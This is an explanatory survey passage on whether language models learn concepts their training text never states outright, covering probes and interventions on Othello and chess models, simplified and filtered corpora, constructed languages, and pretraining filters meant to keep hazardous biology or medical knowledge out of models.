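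Shortcuts may also be temporary. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on tokens that each combined the outputs of five hidden processes. Nothing in the tokens indicated that there were five. The models learned to track each process separately, which takes 10 dimensions instead of the 242 needed to track every combination. The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which made separate tracking less accurate. The models still began by tracking the processes separately, but with enough noise, they gradually added dimensions during training and represented the processes more accurately. A developer who tested a model early in training might therefore find only a rough substitute for a concept that the finished model would represent in full.

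## Board positions inside models trained only on lists of moves

The hidden state behind a written record of a board game is the position on the board, which is easy to draw. The record lists only the moves, but which moves are legal depends on the position, so a model that predicts moves can lower its loss by keeping track of the position. Researchers have studied this mostly with Othello, which has simple rules and very plain records.

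Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player who can't do this misses a turn. The record lists only the squares where the players put their discs, such as "D3". It leaves out who made each move and which discs changed colour. A disc can change colour several times in a game, each time because of a move on another square.

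### Training a network on Othello moves

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on records of 20 million Othello games played with random legal moves. Later papers call the network OthelloGPT. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc, which excludes the four central squares because they are full from the start. Nobody gave the network the rules or showed it a board. Each token was initially represented by random numbers, which contained no information about which squares are adjacent, such as B4 and C4.

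After training, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time in games it had not seen, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To test whether memorising games could explain this, Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and trained a new network on 20 million of the others. The new network's top prediction was illegal 0.02 per cent of the time, so memorisation cannot explain the result.

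### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the network's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time, but two-layer probes had an error rate of 1.7 per cent on activations from the network's best layer.

As in the poker study, the use of two-layer probes leaves some doubt about what the model itself represents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probes, and not the model, computed the board position. Li and colleagues had already trained the same kind of probe on an untrained network, and it was wrong about 26 per cent of the time. An untrained network still passes on some information about the moves, so a probe that could compute the board by itself should have made fewer errors. But the trained network might have done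 only part of the computation, and the probe the rest.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt by changing the labels. They trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or empty, from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes were right 99.6 per cent of the time at the best layer, compared with 75 per cent for linear probes trained to identify black and white.

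The relative labels "mine" and "yours" suit the task because both players move by trapping the other side's discs, so a network that uses these labels needs one set of rules instead of two. A black disc is then "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's, and no single direction in the activations stands for black. A researcher who used only linear probes for black and white would have missed most of the network's representation of the board. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) notes that linear probes on chess models also work for "mine" and "yours" but not for white and black.

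The probes also cover the four central squares. Even if all the best probe's mistakes had been on those four, its error rate there would have been only 6.4 per cent (0.4 × 64 / 4). The network therefore represents who owns squares whose names never appeared in its input.

The model also represents how the squares are arranged. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) showed that the 192 directions for the board, one for each of the three possible states of each square, can be built from one vector per square and one per state. When they plotted the vectors for the squares, the rows and columns of the board appeared in order.

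### Editing the board inside the network

Even if a probe accurately recovers the board position from a network, the network may not use that position to choose its moves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) cites recent philosophical arguments that a feature counts as a representation only if the network uses it. Researchers can test whether the network uses the board by changing the position inside the network, leaving the list of moves alone, and checking whether the network's choice of move changes.

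In each of 1,000 unfinished games, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output for that square changed, for example from a white disc to a black one. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it predicted. They also tested 1,000 cases with positions that no legal game can reach. Nanda and colleagues needed only to add the vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at each layer.

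| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, reachable position (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's colour, unreachable position (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

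The network's predictions matched the edited board almost perfectly, even though the moves in its input implied a different one. The unreachable positions are especially informative because no game in the training data could have included them. The network seems to compute legal moves from the states of individual squares.

### Other models and other rules

The result holds in more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello moves. When the models were trained on the full set of random games, each one's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1 per cent of the time, whether or not it had first learned ordinary language. The error rate rose to about 3 to 6 per cent when the models had to predict two moves in a row.

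Yuan and Søgaard also argued that probing one square at a time can pick up accidental correlations and reveals little about how a model represents the whole board. They instead looked for a simple mapping between the activations of different models, and found that the mapped activations matched closely. This shows that the models learned similar things from the same games, but probes or edits are needed to show that they learned to represent a board.

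In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on mixtures of games in which the same moves can produce different boards. In one variant, only the discs at the two ends of a trapped line change colour, so in a trapped line of four, the middle two stay the same. Many lists of moves are legal in both this variant and ordinary Othello but lead to different positions.

A network trained on both ordinary Othello and a variant with different rules represented the two games' boards in nearly the same way. Editing the network's representation of one game's board worked almost as well with vectors from the other game's probes as with vectors from its own. The representations differed mainly on squares where the two sets of rules often give different results. When a list of moves fitted both games, a small group of components in the fourth and fifth layers determined which rules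 the network applied. Of the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one game, 48 per cent normally went to moves legal in ordinary Othello. Chawla and colleagues could raise that share to 68 per cent or lower it to 1 per cent by adjusting these components in opposite directions.

The network did not track both boards when one was very unlikely. In another variant, trapped discs disappear and the rules for legal moves are looser, so only about 19 in 20 million random games would still be legal in ordinary Othello after ten moves. On lists of moves that were legal in both games, a probe for the ordinary board was about 99 per cent accurate, but one for the variant's board was about 67 per cent accurate. Tracking the variant's board would hardly ever have reduced the loss.

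Chawla and colleagues also scrambled the names of the squares, so that the token for one square stood for another, and trained a network on both the ordinary and the scrambled records. The network's two internal boards had an average similarity of 0.03, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. After a rotation, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for randomly shuffled vectors treated in the same way. The network had learned the same map from both kinds of record. The map depended on how the tokens were used in the games, so a developer who consistently replaced dangerous terms with meaningless codes should not expect to remove the concepts behind them.

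### Chess and the skill of the players

Chess records contain a little more information than Othello records. In "Nf3", for example, "N" stands for a knight and "f3" for the square it moves to. But the records don't describe the board position or the players' skill.

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two networks on 16 million human games, using only the 32 characters needed to record the moves. The larger network made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time. Linear probes identified what was on each square, out of 13 possibilities, with 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.7 per cent for an untrained network. Karvonen then deleted a piece that the network was about to move from its internal representation of the board. This raised the share of its moves that were legal with that piece gone from 40.5 to 92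 per cent. Before the edit, most of the illegal moves were moves of the missing piece. The edit also made the network's representation of some other pieces less distinct.

Strong and weak players choose different moves, so a network can predict moves better if it estimates the players' skill. A linear probe on the trained network distinguished players rated below 1,550 from those rated above 2,050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy. A probe on an untrained network reached 69.3 per cent, so training accounts for only part of that accuracy.

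Karvonen found stronger evidence by intervening on the network's activations. He derived a "skill" vector from the difference between the activations for strong and weak players. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding the vector raised the larger network's win rate against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent. The random moves may have resembled weak play, leading the network to predict more weak moves. In games from the normal starting position, adding the vector helped only slightly, but subtracting it cut the win rate from 69.6 to 11.9 per cent.

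### One map or many local rules

Some researchers doubt that OthelloGPT has learned a tidy map of the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the model works out the board from many separate rules, each covering a small area. One rule is that if someone has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct its errors.

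A person following the record of a game can update the board after each move, for up to 60 moves, but an eight-layer network must work out the position in eight layers. It also can't start from the finished board it computed for the previous move, because that board is available only in the later layers. Commenters on the post suggested that many small simultaneous checks might therefore be close to the best available method, and could still amount to an algorithm.

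Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, trained a decision tree to predict each neuron's activity from the state of the board and the latest move. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions. In the sixth layer, trees at most four questions deep explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond when a particular pattern makes a move legal, such as an empty square followed along a diagonal by one of the opponent's discs and then one of the player's own.

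To check that the neurons did what the rules described, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one pattern. They measured how this changed the probability the model gave to a move when that pattern made it legal, and when a different pattern did. Outside the middle of the board, the probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases with the matching pattern and 0.76 per cent of cases with the other one. The neurons had the expected effect, but in about two-thirds of the matching cases the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, so other parts of the network must also help to predict it.

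Rules like these don't replace the map, because they depend on the state of the squares. Singh and colleagues' decision trees worked about as well with the board that probes read from the network as with the true board. OthelloGPT seems to use local rules both to work out the board and to find legal moves on it. A developer who wanted to keep the board out of the network would have failed whether or not the network uses local rules.

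#### Gaps in the map

The network's internal representation of the board is less complete than the probe results suggest. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, the network often identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it finishes computing the board. It may use simpler methods when few empty squares remain, although editing the represented board still changed its predictions at that stage.

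Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello models on small datasets that gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1. A model that relied on the board should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same position, and should often give different answers for different positions. Instead, the models tended to treat different positions as alike if the positions allowed the same next moves. Probes cannot detect this tendency, because they can read both the board and the set of legal moves from the same activations.

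Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, help explain why these models represent the board and why they represent some squares less accurately than others. They divided the squares at each point in a game into those that affect which moves are legal next and those that don't. Linear probes read the second group less accurately than the first, but still better than chance. Training improves the representation of the second group indirectly, because later predictions can draw on the information and because the network uses the same weights at every point in the game, including points where those squares do affect the next legal moves.

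The choice of training and test games also matters. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work in which a model trained on championship games predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another opening that led to the same board. The model trained on random games did not have this problem. Li and colleagues had only about 140,000 championship games, and expert players avoid most legal moves. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained chess models directly on the correct positions, but tests on random legal games still exposed errors that tests on human games had missed. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) proposes a harsher test that builds legal chess games designed to force a model into predicting an illegal move.

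Cao and colleagues also looked for the rules of the game in OthelloGPT. Linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and identify whether an illegal move used an occupied square, failed to trap any pieces or was legal only for the other player. The researchers have not yet tested whether changing this information changes the network's predictions, so the evidence that the network uses the board is much stronger than the evidence that it uses the rules.

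### What a list of moves contains

OthelloGPT can write only the names of squares, so it cannot state facts about the board. Yet it represents who owns each square and uses that information to choose its moves. No game record contains a statement that the disc on D3 is black, but the moves together determine its color. A model can therefore learn a concept from the evidence in its training data, even if every statement about that concept has been removed.

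A list of moves is unusually good evidence of the position on the board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats Othello as a deterministic process, in which each move turns one board into exactly one other. A complete list of moves fits only one position, and Li and colleagues point out that a program to compute that position is easy to write. Few of the subjects a developer might want to keep from a model leave such complete traces in text. Removing all the words for diseases from a corpus of diaries would leave the symptoms, but they would often fit several illnesses. The skill of chess players is more like these subjects, because moves only hint at it. Karvonen's probe distinguished weak players from strong ones fairly well, but it had difficulty with players whose ratings were close.

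A developer could remove much of the evidence about board positions from Othello records by shuffling the moves within each game. A network trained on the shuffled records could still learn which squares were occupied, but in most cases not who owned them. It also couldn't reliably predict legal moves, since those depend on who owns each square.

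## Models trained on simplified, filtered or constructed language

A record of Othello moves is a very small language about a single subject, so a developer who wanted a useful model would have to restrict ordinary prose instead. Researchers have rewritten text in simpler words, deleted every sentence that contains a particular construction, and taught models invented languages. Most wanted to train small models cheaply or to understand how people learn grammar, but their results also show what a model loses when its training language is restricted.

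### The same text in simpler words

In *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, Velasco and Roque (2025) took 2 billion tokens of educational web pages and had a language model, Llama 3.1, rewrite each paragraph in shorter sentences and more common words while keeping its main content. They then trained two models from scratch at each of six sizes, from 28 million to 500 million parameters, one on the original text and one on the simplified text.

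The table gives some of their scores as percentages, with the model trained on the original text first in each pair. The tests of grammar and world knowledge offer two options, so guessing would score 50. In the entity-tracking test, the model has to identify what has happened to the things a passage mentions, and guessing would score 20.

| Parameters | Grammar | World knowledge | Entity tracking | Easy science questions |
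|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 million | 67.8 / 66.9 | 52.8 / 52.7 | 16.2 / 18.8 | 33.3 / 31.9 |
| 58 million | 69.7 / 70.7 | 52.7 / 53.8 | 26.4 / 18.4 | 39.1 / 33.6 |
| 79 million | 70.7 / 70.4 | 54.1 / 53.1 | 28.9 / 20.7 | 38.8 / 38.1 |
| 124 million | 71.6 / 71.3 | 54.1 / 54.0 | 25.1 / 21.8 | 38.1 / 38.9 |
| 256 million | 72.4 / 72.5 | 56.2 / 55.1 | 29.7 / 22.6 | 42.1 / 38.8 |
| 500 million | 72.2 / 72.6 | 56.7 / 54.9 | 20.8 / 22.1 | 41.0 / 34.0 |

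Simplifying the training text made almost no difference to the models' grammar scores. Models trained on the original text usually scored slightly higher on world knowledge, and at the four middle sizes they scored 3 to 8 points higher on entity tracking. At the smallest and largest sizes, the models trained on simplified text did better on entity tracking, but all four models at those sizes scored close to guessing level. Velasco and Roque seem to have pretrained only one model of each size on each corpus, so some of these differences may be due to chance. After fine-tuning on seven comprehension tasks, the two models of each size had average scores within a point of each other.

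The simplified text may have hurt entity tracking because Llama removed some mentions of entities along with the difficult words. In one original paragraph, someone sits in an office regretting that they did not object to a man's remarks. The simplified version leaves out the office and changes the man to "someone". By Velasco and Roque's measure, about a fifth of the rewritten paragraphs were less than 80 per cent similar in meaning to the originals.

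Simple language in itself does not seem to damage entity tracking. A follow-up paper, *Beyond Repetition* (Roque and Velasco, 2025), compared models trained twice on the original text with models trained on a mixture of the original and simplified versions. The mixture raised the entity-tracking score from 22.4 to 28.1 for models with 124 million parameters and from 30.1 to 35.0 for models with 256 million.

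This was also a very mild restriction. The simplified corpus still contained 2.76 million different words, down from 5.23 million, a count that must include many names, numbers and misspellings.

#### Two thousand words

Yang, Kindratenko and Zhai (2025), in *TinyHelen's First Curriculum*, had GPT-4 rewrite about 100 million tokens of web pages, books, conversations and other text using simple grammar and only the 2,000 most common words. The resulting corpus had 71 million tokens. Mathematical problems were not rewritten. GPT-4 also removed advertisements and web links, replaced people's names with names from a fixed list, and made most dates vague.

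The researchers trained four kinds of small network, each with about 14 million parameters, on prose from either the original or the rewritten corpus. All four did better on average after training on the rewritten prose, although there was less of it. On a scale where 1 means the best score on every task and 0 the worst, a Llama-style network scored 0.68 after training on the rewritten prose and 0.56 after training on the original.

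However, the comparison favoured the simplified corpus. The researchers had rewritten the test questions in the same simple language, and all the networks used a 2,000-token vocabulary fitted to the simplified text. Removing the advertisements probably helped too. The tests also could not detect most of what the simplified corpus had lost, because they covered only what the simplified language could express.

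The rewritten samples are more informative about whether a small vocabulary removes concepts. One original passage explained histiocytosis, a disease in which a person has too many immune cells called histiocytes. GPT-4 called it "HI Illness" and wrote that patients have too many "HI cells". A model trained on the rewritten passage could still learn what goes wrong in the disease. Writers of Basic English could treat technical terms in much the same way. Another original passage said a customer had owned a product since 1996, which GPT-4 changed to "a long time ago". A model could not recover the year from the new passage.

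### Leaving out a construction

Filtered corpus training changes fewer things at once than rewriting a whole corpus does. Researchers delete only the sentences that contain a chosen construction, train a model on the rest, and compare it with a matched model that saw the deleted sentences. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024), a doctoral thesis with a chapter on the method, concludes that language models can generalise from indirect evidence.

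Linguists call examples of a grammatical construction direct evidence of it. Indirect evidence, as *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) explains, consists of other sentences from which a learner must infer what is grammatical. Someone who had never seen the phrase "let alone" could learn something about how it works from "much less". Removing only the direct evidence is therefore closer to deleting the words for a thing than to deleting all the evidence of it. The same method would work for concepts like money or infection, although they are not rules of grammar.

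#### "Let alone"

In "Max won't eat shrimp, let alone squid", the phrase "let alone" implies that Max is even less likely to eat squid. Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Let Alone*, found fewer than 300 examples of the phrase in a corpus of about 100 million words. They trained models with 97 million parameters on that corpus and on filtered versions of it.

Three of their tests covered the form of "let alone", which normally needs a negative such as "won't", cannot join two complete clauses, and does not fit into sentences like "It is shrimp let alone squid that Max won't eat". A fourth tested meaning. After reading that someone couldn't afford the red sunglasses, let alone the black ones, a model should assign a higher probability to the black ones being more expensive. Guessing would score 25 per cent on each test, because a model had to be right with the colours in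 both orders. The shares in the table are approximate.

| Sentences removed | Share of corpus | Needs a negative | Joining clauses | "It is ..." sentences | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 98.6 | 88.1 | 96.5 | 4.9 |
| "Let alone", "much less", "never mind", "not to mention" | 0.02% | 91.9 | 97.6 | 93.7 | 9.3 |
| The same, plus "more than" and "less than" | 0.5% | 84.9 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 11.2 |
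| Every sentence with "let" | 1.2% | 71.8 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| Every sentence with "alone" | 0.1% | 85.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Every sentence with either word | 1.3% | 62.9 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 6.4 |

Models trained without "let alone" or closely related expressions still learned most of the restrictions on its form. They failed the test of meaning, but filtering did not cause this, because models trained on the full corpus also failed. The models had almost no preference between the two statements about the sunglasses, so a slight bias unrelated to meaning could have pushed their scores below chance. GPT-4.1, a far larger model, got 94 per cent right when given the same items as multiple-choice questions. The models that failed were probably too small or trained on too little text.

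Deleting every sentence with "let" or "alone" lowered scores much more, with two of the three scores for form falling almost to zero. This may be because every test sentence contained "let alone", and so included at least one word that these models had never seen in training. A person would also struggle to judge sentences built around an unknown word. The models trained without "let" had still seen "much less", but Scivetti and colleagues did not test them on it. Any experiment that deletes a word needs to test for the concept without using that word.

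#### Questions and reflexives

Linguists have long debated how children learn rules they hear very few examples of. To turn "The boy who is in the corner is smiling" into a question, for example, an English speaker has to move the second "is" to the front, although moving the first would be a simpler rule. Noam Chomsky and others have argued that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar, because what they hear is not enough to teach them such rules.

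Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested this with models trained on the amount of language a young child might hear. For the question rule, they removed questions whose subject contains a relative clause (0.22 per cent of sentences). For the rule that makes "The boy said the girl likes herself" correct and "The boy said the girl likes himself" wrong, they removed sentences in which a word like "herself" follows at least two nouns or pronouns (0.067 per cent). The comparison models were trained on the same number of sentences, with direct evidence included at its natural rate. The table shows the percentage of sentence pairs in which transformers preferred the correct sentence. Guessing would score 50.

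| Words of training text | Questions, evidence removed / left in | Reflexives, evidence removed / left in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 55.7 / 55.0 | 52.8 / 53.4 |
| 30 million | 54.7 / 53.3 | 57.6 / 57.3 |
| 50 million | 53.8 / 54.1 | 65.1 / 62.1 |

Removing the direct evidence made hardly any difference. For questions this is a weak result, because models trained with the evidence did only slightly better than guessing, so their scores had little room to fall. GPT-2, which trained on far more text, scored 78.7 per cent. The reflexives are more informative, but the score of 65.1 per cent averages two very different results. The models were right about 80 per cent of the time on sentences like the one about the boy and the girl, but half the time on sentences like "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself".

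The filter also missed a few sentences. The researchers checked 1,000 of the remaining sentences with reflexives and found six that still contained direct evidence, including "People like her don't often get themselves murdered." They estimated that about 30 such sentences remained among 1.5 million, too few to matter for their purposes.

#### Finding the indirect evidence

If models learn a construction without seeing it, they must learn it from other sentences. To find those sentences, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (*Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, 2026) trained models with about 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and tested them on 15 grammatical phenomena.

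Ideally, they would have retrained a model without each sentence in turn to see how much worse it became, but that would have taken millions of training runs. They estimated the effect with a method called influence functions, which is based on the formula

f(without sentence i) − f(with sentence i) ≈ (1/N) qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ.

Here *f* is a loss that is high when the model fails to prefer grammatical sentences, and *N* is the number of training sentences. The gradient gᵢ describes how the loss on sentence *i* changes with the weights, and *q* is the corresponding gradient for *f*. The matrix *H* describes how the average training loss curves around the trained weights. A sentence has a high score if adjusting the weights to predict it better would also improve the model's grammar. Dai and colleagues also corrected for the size of each sentence's gradient, so that a few very large ones would not dominate.

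For each of 15 phenomena, the researchers set aside the direct evidence, removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained (about 2.5 per cent of the corpus) and trained new models. In every case, accuracy fell more than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The biggest falls were mostly for phenomena that the original models had not learned well.

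Removing the 60,000 sentences whose vocabulary was most like that of the test sentences did less damage. Removing 60,000 direct examples also did less damage for the five phenomena that had enough of them to compare. The influential sentences shared part of the construction's structure at a median of 4.7 times the rate in the random group, but their vocabulary was only slightly closer to that of the test sentences. A developer who searched for telltale words would therefore have missed many of the influential sentences.

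A developer could use the same method to look for the indirect evidence of a dangerous skill, but would first have to train a model that had the skill and write a test for it. Even then, one round of removal might not be enough. Dai and colleagues' models scored a median of only 11.4 points lower than models trained on the full corpus, a much smaller drop than if a model had completely lost a rule it had learned well.

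### A model learns Toki Pona

These experiments all used varieties of English, which has a very large vocabulary even after filtering. Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected texts in 21 constructed languages, with English translations, for *ConlangBench*. They fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B on eight of these languages, including Toki Pona, which has a tiny vocabulary.

The model was asked to translate "My hovercraft is full of eels" into Toki Pona before training and at several points during it. Before training, it produced an ungrammatical sentence that meant roughly "I fix eels" and kept the English word "eels". After 4,096 tokens, its translation meant "I want an emotional house", and after 65,536 it wrote that its house had many eels, still using the English word. After 262,144 tokens, it wrote *tomo tawa telo mi li jo e kala linja*, or "My water-moving house has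 a rope fish". The human translation also used "water-moving house" for the hovercraft and "rope fish" for the eels.

The model already had the concept of a hovercraft from English and learned to paraphrase it in Toki Pona, as human speakers of the language do. It may not have invented the paraphrase, since *tomo tawa telo* is also a common expression for a boat.

The ambiguity of such compounds shows up in the scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches the characters and words of a reference translation. Fine-tuning raised the model's score for translating English into Toki Pona from 13.3 to 59.6. Its score for translating Toki Pona into English rose only from 23.2 to 41.1, the lowest among the eight languages. The two strongest commercial models in the study, which Jeong and colleagues did not fine-tune, averaged 52.1 into Toki Pona and 34.5 out of it. Most of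 the other languages showed the opposite pattern.

A developer might use a language model to translate an entire training corpus into Toki Pona. The translation would describe most of the things in the original but blur many distinctions between them, unless the translator spelled them out. A new model trained on the translation might never learn that hovercraft differ from boats, and it would probably know much less about boats than a model trained on the original.

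### The missing experiment

The direct test would be to train a model from scratch on a language designed to lack a concept, such as number, colour or negation, and check whether the model forms the concept anyway. A search of the literature found no such experiment.

The study closest to this question is about the number zero. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained models on 10,000 arithmetic problems such as "4+9-8+8=13". No problem added or subtracted zero or had zero as its answer. The symbol "0" appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10. The researchers then tested the models on problems like "3-3" and "2+6+0".

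Some of the models first learned English from web pages. Zeng and colleagues had removed arithmetic and mathematical symbols from those pages and turned most numerals into words, leaving 45 per cent of the documents. None of the models learned to handle zero, with or without this English training. Two larger models, with about a billion parameters each, whose original training included ordinary mathematics, also failed when the researchers gave them new symbols for the digits and trained them on the same kind of problems.

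The models learned about zero quickly once their training included examples of it. With 64 problems involving zero in the training set, a model already trained on English solved more than 60 per cent of the test problems, and with 1,024 it solved more than 90 per cent. Models that had not been trained on English needed about twice as many examples to do equally well. This fits Carey's view that language helps learners acquire concepts of number, although the experiment does not show which parts of English helped.

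Zero was also hard partly because it is at the end of the range. When Zeng and colleagues left out other digits instead, models did better on those in the middle, such as 4 and 5, than on 0 or 9.

The web pages still contained number words and words like "nothing", but the arithmetic problems left out nearly all the evidence of how zero behaves in a sum. The experiment therefore did not test a language without a concept of zero, and it shows more about deleting evidence than about deleting words. Zeng and colleagues also judged the models mainly by their written answers, so a model might have represented "none left" without connecting it to the symbol "0".

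To test directly whether a model can represent number without words for it, researchers could write stories that contain no numerals, number words or plurals, but in which quantities still affect what happens. In one story, Anna, Ben, Carla, David, Ella and Farid might arrive at a table with a red chair, a blue chair, a green chair, a white chair and a black chair, so Farid has to stand. The researchers could train one model on these stories and a comparison model on the same stories in ordinary English. They could then use probes to test whether each model distinguishes five from six, and teach both models a new word for six to compare how many examples each needs.

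The hardest part might be writing enough of these stories without inventing replacements for the missing words, such as GPT-4's "HI cells". Designers of a language without negation would also have to decide whether to remove "empty", "refuse" and "without".

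## Removing a whole subject from the training text

Several groups have trained models on ordinary English with one subject removed, though no one seems to have trained a model on a language without number words. Some groups wanted to keep dangerous knowledge out of models, and others tested the method on a harmless subject such as medicine. Their results are the strongest evidence that restricting a model's training text can restrict the model.

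### Filtering out hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. As a safe stand-in for the dangerous knowledge, they used the subjects covered by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that experts wrote for this purpose.

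To build a blocklist, the researchers first used a language model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers on these subjects, then kept 6,178 that were much less common in other biology papers. About 92 per cent of the documents in the main training corpus contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in without further checks. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, could then estimate whether each remaining document was really about the subject. Using both stages added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

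The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A long first stage used web pages, and a short final stage added more scientific papers and exercises. For some models they skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more blocked terms. Scores in the table are percentages. Guessing would give a score of 25 on the hazard test, and the last column is the average of four tests of general knowledge, everyday reasoning and reading.

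| Filter | Hazard test, all options shown | Hazard test, each answer rated alone | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.0 |
| Blocklist only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist only, with the classifier added in the final stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

The filtered models scored about as well as guessing when they had to rate each answer without seeing the others. When they could see all four options, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. They may have found clues in the options. Three other models had answered 32 per cent of the original questions correctly without seeing the questions. O'Brien and colleagues left those questions out of the multiple-choice scores above, but weaker clues may have remained in the others.

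Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests does not explain the lower scores. The researchers further trained an unfiltered model and a filtered one on about 99,000 questions about other subjects, and both improved by only about two points on the hazard test.

The knowledge was also hard to put back. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on text about the removed subject, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens. This was more than ten times as much as models resisted when developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid that suppression but restored nothing in the filtered models. One would expect this if the knowledge had never formed in them.

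### Removing medicine one token at a time

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) came closer to deleting words. They tried to remove a model's knowledge of medicine while keeping its knowledge of biology. A classifier labelled each token in the training text as medical or not. It used the words on both sides of the token, because a word like "virus" may come from a passage about computers. They wanted it to label whole phrases such as "insert the catheter" as medical, not just the word "catheter".

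The researchers then used one of two methods to keep the model from learning to predict the medical tokens. With loss masking, the model still read these tokens, but its errors in predicting them did not count towards the loss. Removal also replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never read it. Given "The nurse had to insert the catheter before lunch", a model trained with removal might read "The nurse had to", some placeholders and "before lunch".

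Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They filtered medical tokens out of the text for some models, removed whole documents that a classifier had judged to be medical for others, and left the text unfiltered for the rest. The largest models trained with either kind of filtering scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores but had no noticeable effect on subjects further from medicine.

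The models' written answers show how they misunderstood medical questions. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, a model trained with token removal said a cold is a lack of heat, usually below 10°C. Another, trained with loss masking, blamed botulism on bullying and social media. The word "cold" had kept only its everyday sense, much as "free" in Newspeak can still describe a dog without lice.

#### What the compute slowdown measures

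For their largest models, Rathi and Radford report a compute slowdown on medicine of more than 7,000 for token removal and about 30 for document filtering. To calculate it, they measured a filtered model's loss on medical papers and estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need in training to reach the same loss:

slowdown = C_filtered / C_unfiltered.

A slowdown of 7,000 means that an unfiltered model could have become equally good at predicting medical papers with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

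In these experiments, larger models also trained on proportionally more text, so computation grew roughly with the square of model size. On medical papers, the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal was therefore about as good as an ordinary model with 22 million parameters, and the one trained with document filtering was about as good as an ordinary model with 330 million. The smallest model in the main series had 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending a trend below that size and is probably a rough estimate.

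A large slowdown can also come from a fairly small difference in loss, because loss falls slowly as computation increases. If loss were proportional to C^(−0.05), for example, where C is the amount of computation, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 1.56 times as high, and a 30-fold slowdown about 1.19 times as high.

Part of the difference may be in what a model can express rather than what it represents. A model that has never been trained to predict a medical term will tend to give it a very low probability, which raises the loss whatever else the model has learned about medicine. Rathi and Radford used exams and written answers partly because loss is not an entirely fair measure of a method that directly interferes with the loss.

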